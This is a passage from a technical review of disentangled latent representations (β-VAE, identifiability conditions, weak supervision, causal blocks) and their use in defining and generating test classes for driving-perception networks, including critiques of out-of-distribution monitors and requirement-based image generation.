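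The proof by Reizinger and colleagues requires as many latent axes as there are pixels, which no practical model has, though the sprite results suggest that the conclusion holds more widely. For β-VAE, it also requires the product β*s*² to approach zero, where *s*² is the pixel noise that the decoder assumes. This product determines which factors a model drops, so the proof applies where the model drops almost nothing. They leave open whether β-VAEs in practice are close to this case.

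### Small changes that break the benchmarks

If the success of β-VAE depends on how the factors change the pixels, changing the pixels slightly should make it fail. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius tested this on dSprites and 3D Shapes in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021). They trained several β-VAEs on each data set and picked one that separated the factors well and one that mixed them badly. They then trained another network to make small additions to the images, so that the images became easier to reconstruct from the mixed code and harder to reconstruct from the separated one. The additions changed no pixel value by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D Shapes, and every image kept its factor values.

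They then trained new models on the changed images, with ten random seeds each. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size to the original images. The table gives average mutual information gaps.

| Method | 3D Shapes | Changed | Noise | dSprites | Changed | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
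| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The result is clear on 3D Shapes, where the changed images reduced β-VAE almost to the level of a plain autoencoder (0.06), while random noise did no harm. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which has no clouds and learns from the order of images in time, was unaffected. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because noise alone lowered the autoencoders' scores, and it lowered FactorVAE's more than the designed changes did. Stronger penalties restored some of the separation, but mostly in models that had begun to drop factors.

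Zietlow and colleagues designed the changes to cause this failure, so their results don't measure how often it happens in ordinary data. However, the results show that the factors and their distribution aren't enough to determine the axes a β-VAE finds. Two cameras could record the same streets under the same conditions and still lead to different latent classes if their image processing differs in certain ways. Zietlow and colleagues consider it an open question whether real images have the convenient structure of the benchmarks.

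### Orthogonality as a condition for recovery

The penalty explains a tendency, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds the true factors. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, give conditions under which the factors are identifiable from unlabelled images. Let *f* now be the true function that turns factor values *z* into an image. The main condition is that any two factors change the image in orthogonal directions at every point:

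$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}=0\qquad\text{for all } i\neq j .$$

A second condition concerns any two candidate models of the same images. At each image, a rotation *R* relates the directions in which the first model's axes change the image to those of the second. If all derivatives of *R* along single axes are zero at some point, its mixed derivatives must be zero there too. A rotation by the angle *u*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> violates this condition at the origin, because the angle stays at zero along either axis but changes when both coordinates vary. Simon and colleagues argue that an effect seen only when several factors vary together would belong to none of them.

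These two conditions still allow several solutions. For example, we can describe the position of a ball on a rectangular field by its distances from two sides, or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both pairs of coordinates satisfy the orthogonality condition, but only the two side distances can occur in every combination. Some combinations of distance and direction never occur, because the field extends further from its centre towards a corner than towards a side.

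Simon and colleagues therefore require that each factor has a limited range and that every combination of values within these ranges is possible, though the factors may be correlated. If the factors are independent, their ranges need not be limited, but at most one factor may have a normal distribution. In the darkness and rain example, if both factors are normal and affect the image equally, the rotated axes are also independent and orthogonal, so these properties cannot identify the original axes.

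The proof compares two models that satisfy all the conditions and produce the same images. After rescaling each axis, the codes of each model fill a cube, and the map between the cubes takes faces to faces and corners to corners. On a face, orthogonality forces one axis of the first model to line up with an axis of the second. Several faces meet at a corner, so all the axes line up there. Smoothness and the condition on joint variation then extend the match from the corner to the whole cube. If some combinations of factor values were missing, the codes might not fill a cube, and the proof would then have no corner to start from.

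#### The experiments

Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that compute the exact likelihood of their data. They used synthetic data with three, six or nine factors, which were either independent or dependent but always acted orthogonally. Half of the flows had an added penalty on non-orthogonal axes. Flows with and without the penalty fitted the data equally well, but only those with it recovered the factors, often almost perfectly. They did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

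Joshi and colleagues showed that correlated factors can inflate the mean correlation coefficient, one of the two scores in this experiment. Such inflation is unlikely to explain the result, because the flows without the penalty had the same factors and scored much lower. The other score, which is zero only for a correct solution, supports the same conclusion. The experiment shows that training can find the factors if the conditions hold, but it provides no evidence that they hold for photographs.

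In a further experiment, Simon and colleagues removed β-VAE's tendency towards orthogonality by replacing the encoder's axis-parallel clouds with flexible ones that could take any orientation. They left the architecture and training procedure otherwise the same. Average DCI disentanglement over ten seeds fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes. The other four scores also fell.

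The flexible model can match the independent prior more closely, so it should have done at least as well if pressure towards independent axes were enough. It did worse, which is good evidence that the shape of the clouds matters. But the standard β-VAE scored only 0.19 on dSprites, so the usual clouds don't ensure a good result, even on simple images.

#### Does this overturn the impossibility theorem?

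Simon and colleagues present their result as a direct challenge to the view that disentanglement without labels is impossible. The impossibility theorem still holds for arbitrary generative models, but the orthogonality condition excludes most of the rival models used to prove it. In the earlier example with an object's position, the rotated coordinates violate the condition at almost every position. The new result supplies the kind of assumptions that Locatello and colleagues had called for.

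The result is still substantial because it doesn't require labels or independent factors. But Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a meaningful factor, not as a property to check in a data set. A tester can't adopt that definition because the safety case has already defined the factors. For example, heavy rain means a certain number of millimetres per hour, whether or not its effect on the image is orthogonal to the effects of other factors.

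Even dSprites doesn't meet the condition exactly. If a long ellipse leans to the right, moving it right and moving it up change many of the same edge pixels in opposite directions. The two changes are far from orthogonal, although horizontal and vertical position are separate factors by construction.

### Rain on wet roads, headlights at night

Operating conditions often violate these assumptions. Suppose nightfall darkens every pixel by the same amount, and water darkens only the road, which covers 30% of the image. The cosine of the angle between the two changes is √0.3, or about 0.55, but orthogonality requires zero. A model could satisfy this condition by using the brightness of the road as one axis and the brightness of everything else as the other. A dry road at dusk could then have the same value on the first axis as a wet road at noon, so no interval on that axis would be a good class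 for "wet road".

Rain and road wetness also fail the condition that every combination be possible. A road can be wet after the rain stops, but an open road doesn't stay dry in prolonged heavy rain. An engineer could replace wetness with the water left over from earlier rain, which can vary more freely. But the test requirement might concern the total amount of water on the road, which an interval on the new axis wouldn't represent.

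Headlights and darkness raise a different problem, because darkness can determine whether the headlights are on, as temperature determines resistance in the circuit example of Joshi and colleagues. If a car's headlights always switch on below a certain light level, their state adds no information to the light level, and images from that car can't reveal two separate factors. The two are separate in principle if the driver sometimes switches the headlights off at night.

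Rare exceptions may not help much in practice. If the headlights are off in one of every 10,000 night images, a set of 100,000 night images contains about ten such cases, which have almost no influence on the average training loss. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that real data may lack combinations that are physically possible, and suggest collecting them deliberately.

Two further requirements are hard to meet at night. The factors must be continuous, but headlights are usually on or off. The image must also determine the value of every factor, even when one of them is at the end of its range, but in complete darkness or very dense fog the camera can't record whether the road is wet.

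*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such assumptions can rarely be verified and that even mild violations break most guarantees. It examines what can be recovered under weaker assumptions. Its method uses information about which factors affect which parts of the observation, and favours models with few such connections. Under some technical conditions, the method can separate factors shared by two parts of the observation from factors that affect only one of them.

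This could help in the road example if water affects only the road pixels, while nightfall affects both the road and the sky. Darkness would then be the shared factor and wetness the one specific to the road, even though their effects aren't orthogonal. But a pedestrian can appear almost anywhere in the image, and the pedestrian's position, size and clothing can all affect the same pixels. This method couldn't separate those factors by which pixels they affect.

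### What correlation does to the axes

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied correlated factors in 4,260 models, of which 2,880 learned without any supervision. They used the six methods from the large study by Locatello and colleagues and made one pair of factors correlated in each data set. Scaling both factors to run from 0 to 1, they drew the pair with probability proportional to

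$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_1-c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A small σ keeps the two values close together. For continuous factors, the chosen settings of σ (0.2, 0.4 and 0.7) correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

They also proved that correlation between factors creates a bias against the right axes. In a standard autoencoder's prior, the axes are independent. If each axis followed one factor, the model would also generate combinations that are rare or absent in the data, which would lower its likelihood. Only mixed axes can therefore reach the best likelihood when factors are correlated, whereas the right axes can tie with mixed ones when factors are independent.

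When darkness and rain are normally distributed and correlated, the prior, like the total correlation penalty, favours their sum and difference over the factors themselves. If both factors change the image equally strongly and in orthogonal directions, so do their sum and difference, and the shape of the clouds doesn't favour the true factors either. Any positive correlation then makes the mixed axes the better choice.

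Träuble and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They correlated object size with viewing angle in 3D Shapes. When the correlation was strong, one latent axis typically followed the two factors as they rose together, and another followed the smaller differences between them. In the table, a higher score means that a pair of factors is harder to separate in the code.

| σ | Approximate correlation | Size and viewing angle | Median of other pairs |
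|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| none | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller on the other data sets. With the strongest correlation, the score for orientation and horizontal position in dSprites was 0.17, against 0.13 for the other pairs. For two joints of the robotic arm in MPI3D, it was 0.20 against 0.16. Standard disentanglement scores average over all the factors, so they didn't reveal the mixed pair.

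The flows of Simon and colleagues avoided this bias because in the dependent case they also learned how the factors depend on each other.

When an axis mixes two correlated factors, test classes based on it are wrong mainly for unusual combinations of those factors. For example, if darkness and rain have a correlation of 0.77 and one axis follows their sum, 89% of the images in its upper half are dark, but half of all dark, dry images fall in the lower half.

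A tester who wanted to generate dark, dry images would also have to look far from the centre of the latent space. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations darker and 1.5 standard deviations drier than average has a code 4.4 standard deviations from the centre. With two axes, the most probable 99% of codes lie within 3.0 standard deviations of the centre. A tool such as CIT4DNN would therefore leave this image out when generating ordinary codes, and would have to target rare codes to produce it.

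Träuble and colleagues also tested whether the decoder can draw such an image. They gave one strongly affected model images of large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with practically zero probability in its training data. The model reconstructed them well, and their codes continued the regular pattern formed by the training images. This model had the highest DCI disentanglement score of the 180 models, so others may do worse.

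### Combinations missing from the training data

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested missing combinations more systematically. They removed certain images from data sets, trained an ordinary variational autoencoder, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on the rest, and then had the models reconstruct the removed images. The tests had three levels of difficulty, shown here with examples from dSprites.

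| Condition | Images left out of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | One combination of all five factors: small ellipses in the bottom right corner, within one range of rotations | Models succeeded |
| Recombination to range | All squares in the right half of the image, at any size, height or rotation | Models failed |
| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half of the image | Models failed |

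In the second condition, the training data included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but no squares on the right. More disentangled models were no better at producing the missing combination, even though separate axes for shape and position should have made it easy. Montero and colleagues also trained decoders that received the true factor values instead of a learned code. Even with these perfectly aligned axes, the decoders couldn't draw a square on the right. On 3D Shapes, models trained on oblong objects and magenta objects, but no magenta oblongs, likewise couldn't produce a magenta oblong.

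One possible explanation is that reconstructing images does not require a model to learn how to combine factors. Montero and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the model received two images and had to change one property of the first, such as its shape, to match the second. The model learned the task with a highly disentangled code. In the range condition, however, its average error (negative log-likelihood) rose from 50 on training examples to 346 on the missing combinations. In the extrapolation condition, it rose from 32 to more than 19,000.

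This is a serious problem for generating tests. A tester filling a gap in 2-way coverage is usually looking for a pair of conditions, such as a cyclist in heavy snow, while everything else can vary. If the pair never occurs in the training images, this is the recombination-to-range condition. In the easy condition, one combination of *all* the factors is missing, but every smaller combination has occurred.

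When the models failed, those with mixed axes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with more disentangled axes tended to replace the missing shape with the most similar one they had seen at that position. A blob is obviously an invalid test, but a clear picture of the wrong object is easy to overlook. A tool that counts coverage from the codes it has chosen would record a cyclist in heavy snow even if the decoder had drawn a pedestrian.

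Re-encoding the generated image might reveal some of these errors, because the code for a familiar substitute should fall in a different cell. An object detector or a person could also check whether the image shows the intended combination.

It isn't obvious why the models of Träuble and colleagues succeeded where those of Montero and colleagues failed. The amount of missing data may be part of the reason. Removing all squares from the right half of dSprites takes out one sixth of the data set. Correlation left out only the extreme combinations of object size and viewing angle, so the models still saw each size at a range of angles, from which they could extrapolate.

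Later studies have not settled the matter. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) discusses Schott and colleagues' evaluation of 17 learning approaches, which had moderate success on artificial data such as 3D Shapes but did much worse on more realistic images. All the models were small by current standards. Montero and colleagues also cite studies in which sufficiently varied training data made new combinations possible without disentangled codes. A generator trained on far more road images might therefore draw the cyclist in heavy snow correctly.

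*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations as unclear. It focuses on factors that interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another, and cites evidence that highly disentangled models fail in this case. For example, switching on a car's headlights changes the image very little at noon, but at night it lights up the road, the signs and anyone crossing. If the training images show lit headlights only by day, the decoder has no examples from which to learn what they would light up at night.

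## Labels, paired images and time as sources of meaning

Unlabelled images alone cannot determine the axes, so Locatello and colleagues recommended studying what a few labels or weaker hints could add. A hint might be that two photographs show the same weather, or that one recording comes from Oslo and another from Madrid. In 2019 and 2020, researchers worked out what several kinds of hint guarantee.

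### Consistency and restrictiveness

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) split disentanglement into two properties. An axis meant for darkness is *consistent* if darkness stays the same whenever the axis keeps its value, however the other axes change. It is *restrictive* if changing this axis alone changes only darkness. The axis disentangles darkness if it has both properties.

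The earlier example with darkness *a* and rain *b* shows how each property affects test classes. A tester labels the upper half of axis *u* "dark" and the upper half of axis *v* "wet".

| Codes | Property of the darkness axis *u* | Purity of "dark" | Purity of "wet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = *a*, *v* = *b* − *a* | consistent only | 100% | 75% |
| *u* = *a* + *b*, *v* = *b* | restrictive only | 75% | 100% |

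Consistency keeps rain out of the darkness classes, and restrictiveness keeps darkness out of the classes on the other axes. Restrictiveness also matters for generated tests. With the codes in the top row, raising *u* while *v* stays fixed makes the image both darker and wetter, so a tester who sees a new failure can't attribute it to darkness.

Shu and colleagues prove which property each kind of added information guarantees, provided that the model exactly reproduces the joint distribution of the images and that information.

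| Information about a factor | Guaranteed property of its axis |
|---|---|
| Its value in each image | consistency |
| Pairs of images that share its value, while everything else varies | consistency |
| Pairs ranked by which image has more of it | consistency |
| Pairs of images that differ only in this factor | restrictiveness |

Darkness labels can't guarantee restrictiveness because the codes *u* = *a*, *v* = *b* − *a* fit those labels perfectly. But the factors' axes are all consistent if and only if they are all restrictive. Training on both image pairs that differ only in darkness and rain and pairs that differ only in rain and traffic guarantees restrictiveness for rain. The proofs allow correlated factors but, like the orthogonality result, require that an image determine the value of every factor.

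Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on 3D Shapes with information about particular factors, and the results mostly matched the theory. Models trained for one property usually also had the other. The supervision doesn't guarantee the second property, so it must come from tendencies built into the models, and a safety argument can't rely on it.

A tester can also measure consistency with pairs that share a factor, without knowing the factor's value:

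$$1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference on the axis, pairs sharing the factor}}{\text{mean squared difference on the axis, random pairs}}$$

If the axes for darkness and rain are rotated by θ, this score is cos² θ, or 0.97 at 10° and 0.5 at 45°. The images in each pair have to differ in other respects, because two equally dark frames from the same drive probably also show the same rain, which would make an axis that mixes the two look consistent.

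Rankings show which end of a rain axis is wetter, but no kind of image pair shows where heavy rain begins, so setting that threshold still requires measured rainfall.

### A hundred labelled images

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested how much 100 or 1,000 labelled images help. They trained more than 52,000 models on dSprites, 3D Shapes, and sets of car and toy images. A hundred images make up between 0.01% and 0.5% of each data set. Each label gave the values of all the factors, except in one condition.

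Labels can be used to select a model or to train one. For selection, many models are trained without labels, and the one with the best disentanglement score on the labelled images is kept. The mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement worked well for choosing the model, even with 100 labelled images. For training, a penalty ties the first factor to the first axis, the second to the second, and so on. The table shows how often training with 100 labels beat selection with 100 labels on a randomly chosen data set and score.

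| Quality of the labels | Training with labels won |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Rounded to at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| Each value has a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| Only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

These win rates don't show how large the gains were. With 1,000 labelled images, training also won more often when only two factors had labels (62.6%). Locatello and colleagues advise labelling many factors roughly instead of a few precisely. This suits road images, where "light, moderate or heavy rain" is much easier to judge than millimetres per hour.

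Rare conditions need more care than these benchmarks suggest. If heavy rain appears in 2% of road images, a random sample of 100 contains two such images on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. The tester would have to look for rainy images to label.

### Pairs with unknown differences

Pairs of images that have something in common are often easy to find, even when their shared features are hard to list exactly. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs can be enough to disentangle the underlying factors. The learner needs to know how many factors differ within a pair, but not which ones. The theorem assumes unlimited data, independent and continuous factors, and a smooth, invertible relation between factors and images. It also requires that, for any two randomly drawn pairs, each factor has some chance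 of being the only one that stays the same within both.

Pairs of consecutive video frames don't meet the last condition for weather. Two frames a tenth of a second apart almost always share both darkness and rain, so the theorem gives no reason to expect separate axes for these factors. Images taken hours apart by a fixed camera would be more useful, since night sometimes falls while the weather stays dry.

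In practice, the number of differing factors is unknown too, so the training method estimates it. The method measures the KL divergence between the two images' clouds on each axis, and treats an axis as unchanged if its divergence is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest values. With divergences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0, the midpoint is 1.55, so only the fourth axis counts as changed. It then averages the two clouds on each unchanged axis before decoding. This penalises axes that mix several factors, because a change in one factor then moves several axes, and averaging any of them loses part of the change.

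The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs of images from five data sets, including photographs of a robotic arm, and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The models trained on pairs had clearly higher DCI disentanglement, and were competitive even with unsupervised models chosen using full labels. The researchers could also select models without labels, because the reconstruction error on pairs was a good guide. The gain was larger when fewer factors differed between the two images in a pair.

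The study's pairs were made by taking a known set of factor values and redrawing some of them, so the study doesn't show how many real pairs a tester would have to collect. An older method that is given a label for the factor that differs generally did better when only that factor differed, but got worse when other factors differed too, which made the label wrong. If a tester pairs a wet and a dry photograph of the same junction, the traffic will probably differ as well.

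### Time and place

Most recordings come with a time and a place, and these can also help to determine the axes. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call such an extra observation an auxiliary variable, *u*. Their model, iVAE, replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on *u*:

$$p(z\mid u)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)}\exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

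Here *n* is the number of factors. The functions *T*<sub>ij</sub> determine the family of factor *i*'s distribution, and the *k* parameters λ<sub>ij</sub>(*u*) determine that distribution's shape at a given time or place. *Q*<sub>i</sub> is a fixed weighting, and *Z*<sub>i</sub> makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a normal distribution whose mean and variance both change, *k* = 2 and the functions are *z* and *z*².

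The factors are identifiable, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each axis, under these main conditions:

- The factors are independent of one another once *u* is known.
- The image is a function of the factors plus independent noise. The function is the same for every *u*, and different factor values give different noise-free images.
- There are at least *nk* + 1 values of *u* whose parameters differ in enough directions. Technically, the *nk* vectors of differences from one reference value must be linearly independent.
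- If *k* is at least 2, the functions *T*<sub>ij</sub> and the image function are sufficiently smooth. If *k* = 1, the single function must also not be steadily rising or falling.

For five normally distributed factors with changing means and variances, the third condition requires at least 11 times or places.

The guarantee fails if the factors are normal and only their means change. Suppose cities differ in their average darkness and rain, but both factors have a variance of 1 everywhere. After a rotation by 45°, the axes are still independent within each city and have a variance of 1, so nothing rules out the rotated model. Suppose instead that darkness has a variance of 4 in one city while rain still has a variance of 1. The rotated axes then have a correlation of −0.6 in that city, so the rotated model violates the first condition and is ruled out.

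Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on synthetic data with five factors and 40 time segments of 1,000 points each. The model reached a mean correlation coefficient above 0.95, while an ordinary autoencoder, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. In the published paper, the researchers also claimed a proof for discrete observations, but they withdrew it after finding an error.

Road data may violate the conditions. Rain clouds darken the sky, so rain and darkness depend on each other even when the place and hour are fixed. If the cars' cameras differ between cities, the function from factors to images also changes with *u*.

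### From single axes to blocks

A recording team observes time and place, but it can also intervene, for example by running sprinklers on a test track. An intervention changes how one or more factors are distributed. In the general nonlinear setting, earlier results recovered single factors only when each factor had two matched interventions that changed it alone and removed its dependence on the other factors.

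Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, relax this requirement by recovering a group of factors instead of single ones. CRL stands for causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden factors and the causal links between them. Each intervention may affect several factors, and the learner needn't know which. All the factors that any intervention targets form a block. If the theorem's conditions hold, a matching group of latent axes contains all the information about the block and none about other factors.

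The method compares environments through the gradient of the log probability density. An intervention changes this gradient only in the directions of the affected factors and their direct causes. Training therefore pushes all differences between environments onto a chosen set of axes. The proof requires that no factor outside the block influences one inside it, and that the interventions together are varied enough to cover every direction within the block. It also assumes independent samples, perfect reconstruction and a known number of factors.

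Suppose a team obtains a "weather" block with two axes for darkness and rain. The block can't encode vehicle positions, but each axis may still be any mixture of darkness and rain, so an interval on one axis isn't guaranteed to be pure. A tester would have to define classes as regions of the whole block. With only two axes, there are few enough cells to check with labels. The condition on outside influences also limits which blocks are possible. If rain reduces traffic and the interventions change only traffic, the theorem doesn't apply, because rain influences the traffic block from outside it.

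Acartürk and colleagues tested the approach on a visual state estimation task, which was to find the six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from two camera views. In the first experiment, the data met the older, stricter conditions for recovering single joints. The table compares averages over the six joints for the label-free method and RoboPEPP, a pose estimator trained on labelled images.

| Method | Labelled share of the training data | Mean squared error (rad²) |
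|---|---|---|
| Label-free | none | 0.105 |
| RoboPEPP | 1% | 0.153 |
| RoboPEPP | 5% | 0.081 |
| RoboPEPP | 100% | 0.006 |

They describe the label-free method as comparable to RoboPEPP with 5% of the labels, although RoboPEPP was better on four of the six joints. The label-free method also used 1,000 separate samples with known angles to convert its axes into radians. That is close to 1% of the labels, or about 1,300 poses, and the label-free method was better on every joint than RoboPEPP with that many. The label-free method's typical error was still about 19°, compared with 4° for RoboPEPP with all the labels.

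The second experiment used continuous video and broke several of the theorem's conditions. In each of six environments, mainly one joint moved, and the others moved slightly. With 32 latent axes and no block penalty, the six designated axes explained 23% of the variance in the joint angles. With the penalty they explained 61%, and all 32 axes together explained 67%. This gain is substantial but comes from a single random seed. The experiment shows that the method can gather information about the joints on a few axes. It does not show that the method can separate weather from traffic, because the block contained all six joints and nothing else in the scene varied.

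### β-VAE monitors for driving scenes

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020) used labels to match latent axes to driving conditions. They wanted a monitor that warns when a scene differs from the training data and identifies the condition responsible. They took images from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 street scenes with written descriptions, and used the descriptions to group the images by time of day, traffic and pedestrians.

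For time of day, they trained a β-VAE on 1,000 daytime images in which other conditions varied. They then compared these images with a mixed set of day and night images and chose the axis whose average KL divergence from the prior differed most between the two sets. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's divergence on this axis exceeds a threshold. They built the traffic and pedestrian monitors in the same way and tested each monitor on 100 images of the familiar kind and 100 of the changed kind.

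| Condition | Threshold, as a percentile of training images | Alarms on familiar images | Alarms on changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 75th | 1% | 95% |
| Traffic | 70th | 10% | 74% |
| Pedestrians | 92nd | 0% | 100% |

The perfect result for pedestrians is much weaker than it looks, because the traffic and pedestrian monitors used the same images, and all the changed images showed both heavy traffic and pedestrians. An axis that responded only to traffic would have scored just as well. This is plausible, since none of the β-VAEs reconstructed the pedestrians.

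The low alarm rates on familiar images are also suspicious. A threshold at the 75th percentile should flag about 25% of images that resemble the training data, but the time-of-day monitor flagged 1%. Sundar and colleagues took the familiar test images from the same scene and the changed ones from several scenes. The familiar images were therefore probably unrepresentative, and an axis that responded to a change of location could have been mistaken for one that detects night.

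This greatly affects class purity. Suppose 10% of all images show night and a tester uses the alarm to define the class "night". The class would be 91% pure with a false alarm rate of 1%, but only 30% pure with the 25% that the threshold implies.

Sundar and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors didn't work reliably in scenes with very varied backgrounds. All the latent axes then encoded the background, and increasing their number to 100 didn't help.

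A follow-up, *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021), replaced the separate models with a single β-VAE. It uses the driving simulator CARLA and nuImages, a set of real road photographs. In one simulation, the rain was heavier than in the steering network's training data, and the network drove the car into a side wall. A monitor that identified rain as the cause could have switched the car to radar or lidar.

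The method uses labels twice. It first computes the mutual information gap from labelled images to guide the choice of β and the number of axes. It then forms groups of images in which one condition varies most, and looks for the axes that respond most strongly within each group. Ideally nothing else would vary in a group, as in pairs of images that differ in a single factor. But in the paper's example of a precipitation group, precipitation rises from 22% to 50% while brightness rises from 9% to 50%, so an axis chosen from these images could just as well represent brightness. Grouping is even harder with real photographs, because the labels in nuImages were often vague and a person had to set the thresholds.

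### Why not sort the images by label?

If someone has to label the conditions anyway, a tester could skip the latent axes and sort the images by label. This is usually better for a finite test set and a known list of conditions, because the classes are as accurate as the labels and the thresholds match those in the requirement.

The case for a latent code is stronger when only a few images have labels. In the few-label study, Locatello and colleagues also trained an encoder on the labelled images alone. On the toy images, it separated the factors less well than the models that also learned from unlabelled images, so the unlabelled images helped. The comparison didn't include an encoder pretrained on other images, though a tester today could easily obtain one.

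Even then, the tester doesn't need aligned axes to sort images. When the darkness and rain axes are rotated by 45°, a simple classifier that takes the whole code as input can still learn from a modest number of labels to recognise dark images, and its "dark" class will be purer than any class defined by an interval on *u* or *v*. Aligned axes are more useful for generating tests, where the tester wants to change only the rain in an image.

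A latent code may also help with conditions that nobody thought to label. A day/night classifier assigns every image to one of the two classes, even if snow covers the camera. A monitor trained on familiar images could, in principle, raise an alarm for such an image without having been trained on an example. The nuScenes results don't show this, because Sundar and colleagues used night images to choose the axis and threshold for the night monitor.

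Testers can also combine labels with latent intervals. They can use labels to collect the night images, then divide these into latent intervals so that the tests cover different kinds of night scene. If interval *j* holds a share *w*<sub>j</sub> of the night images met in service and the network fails on a share *r*<sub>j</sub> of the images in that interval, the failure rate at night is the sum of the products *w*<sub>j</sub>*r*<sub>j</sub>. This holds even if nobody can say what the intervals represent, because the labels already identify every image as a night scene.

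## Classes defined by stated features

A tester who knows which conditions matter can look for images that match them, instead of starting from latent intervals and trying to name each interval. When enough images exist, the tester can sort them by label. Rare conditions may have too few images, so several recent methods generate the missing ones from a description.

### From a requirement to generated images

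*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025) generates a separate set of test images for each written requirement. One requirement is that a driving network must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The conditions on the scene form the precondition, which defines the test class. The rule against accelerating is the postcondition, which a program can check on the network's output.

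This requirement covers only part of Virginia's law against following too closely. It is meant to be lenient enough that any network that violates it also violates the law. That isn't always true in slow traffic, because Virginia's drivers measure the gap in seconds. At 15 km/h, a two-second gap is 8.3 metres, so a car 9 metres behind another is not too close.

The method has three steps:

1. Label the training images with the terms that appear in the requirements, such as "in the same lane". For simulated driving images, a program reads lanes and distances from a graph of the scene. For photographs, a vision-language model can answer a yes-or-no question about each term.
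2. Select the training images that meet the precondition and use them to fine-tune Flux, a text-to-image diffusion model. Each requirement gets its own small set of extra weights.
3. Prompt the tuned model with the precondition, run the network under test on the resulting images, and check the postcondition.

Without fine-tuning, Flux generated driving scenes that differed from the training images, for example in camera height. The study used 23 requirements on four data sets.

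| Data set | Requirements | Example of a precondition | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | a very thick 3 | "3" |
| CelebA-HQ (portraits) | 6 | eyeglasses and a hat | "eyeglasses" |
| SGSM (simulated driving) | 7 | a red or yellow light for the car's lane | decelerate |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 4 | feathers, wings, a beak and two legs | any kind of bird |

On the first three data sets, 91.9% of the generated images met their precondition, according to classifiers trained to recognise each term. The driving images averaged 82.3%, with a range from 65% to 97%. Some of these figures are probably too low. The precondition "in the leftmost lane and not in an intersection" had the lowest figure, but the researchers looked at eight of its images and found that seven clearly met it, including three that the classifiers had rejected.

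### Real and apparent faults

The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements on these three data sets. For each of the ten cases where more than 10% of tests failed, the researchers inspected 30 failing images and estimated a false positive rate below 11.5%, measured as a share of all tests rather than of failures.

The difference matters for the requirement that the car accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. All 30 inspected failures showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The published false positive rate is 11.3% only because about 11% of the tests failed. Since none of the 30 failures was real, we can be 95% confident that at most about 10% of all the failures were real. A class that is almost 90% pure can therefore produce only false alarms, because the postcondition is wrong for exactly the images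 that don't belong in the class. This requirement still counts towards the 17.

The researchers traced the problem to training images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead. After they removed those images and retrained the generator, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image did not meet the precondition either.

Image generators often have trouble with exact quantities. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) describes a test of 52 text-to-image models on clock faces. Even with the time written in digits, most images from the 20 current models contained at least one wrong clock. If a class is defined by a measurable condition, such as a distance of 10 metres or 7.6 mm of rain per hour, the finished images therefore need to be checked against it. This is especially true when the prompt only asks for "heavy rain", which doesn't specify the threshold.

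Other failures were more informative. The driving network often failed to slow down for a red light, and in the images it failed on, the light was far down the road. A developer could respond by limiting the requirement to lights within 25 metres. On ImageNet, when three classifiers all failed to recognise an insect, they often named a flower instead, for example when a moth was sitting on a daisy.

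### Varying what the requirement leaves open

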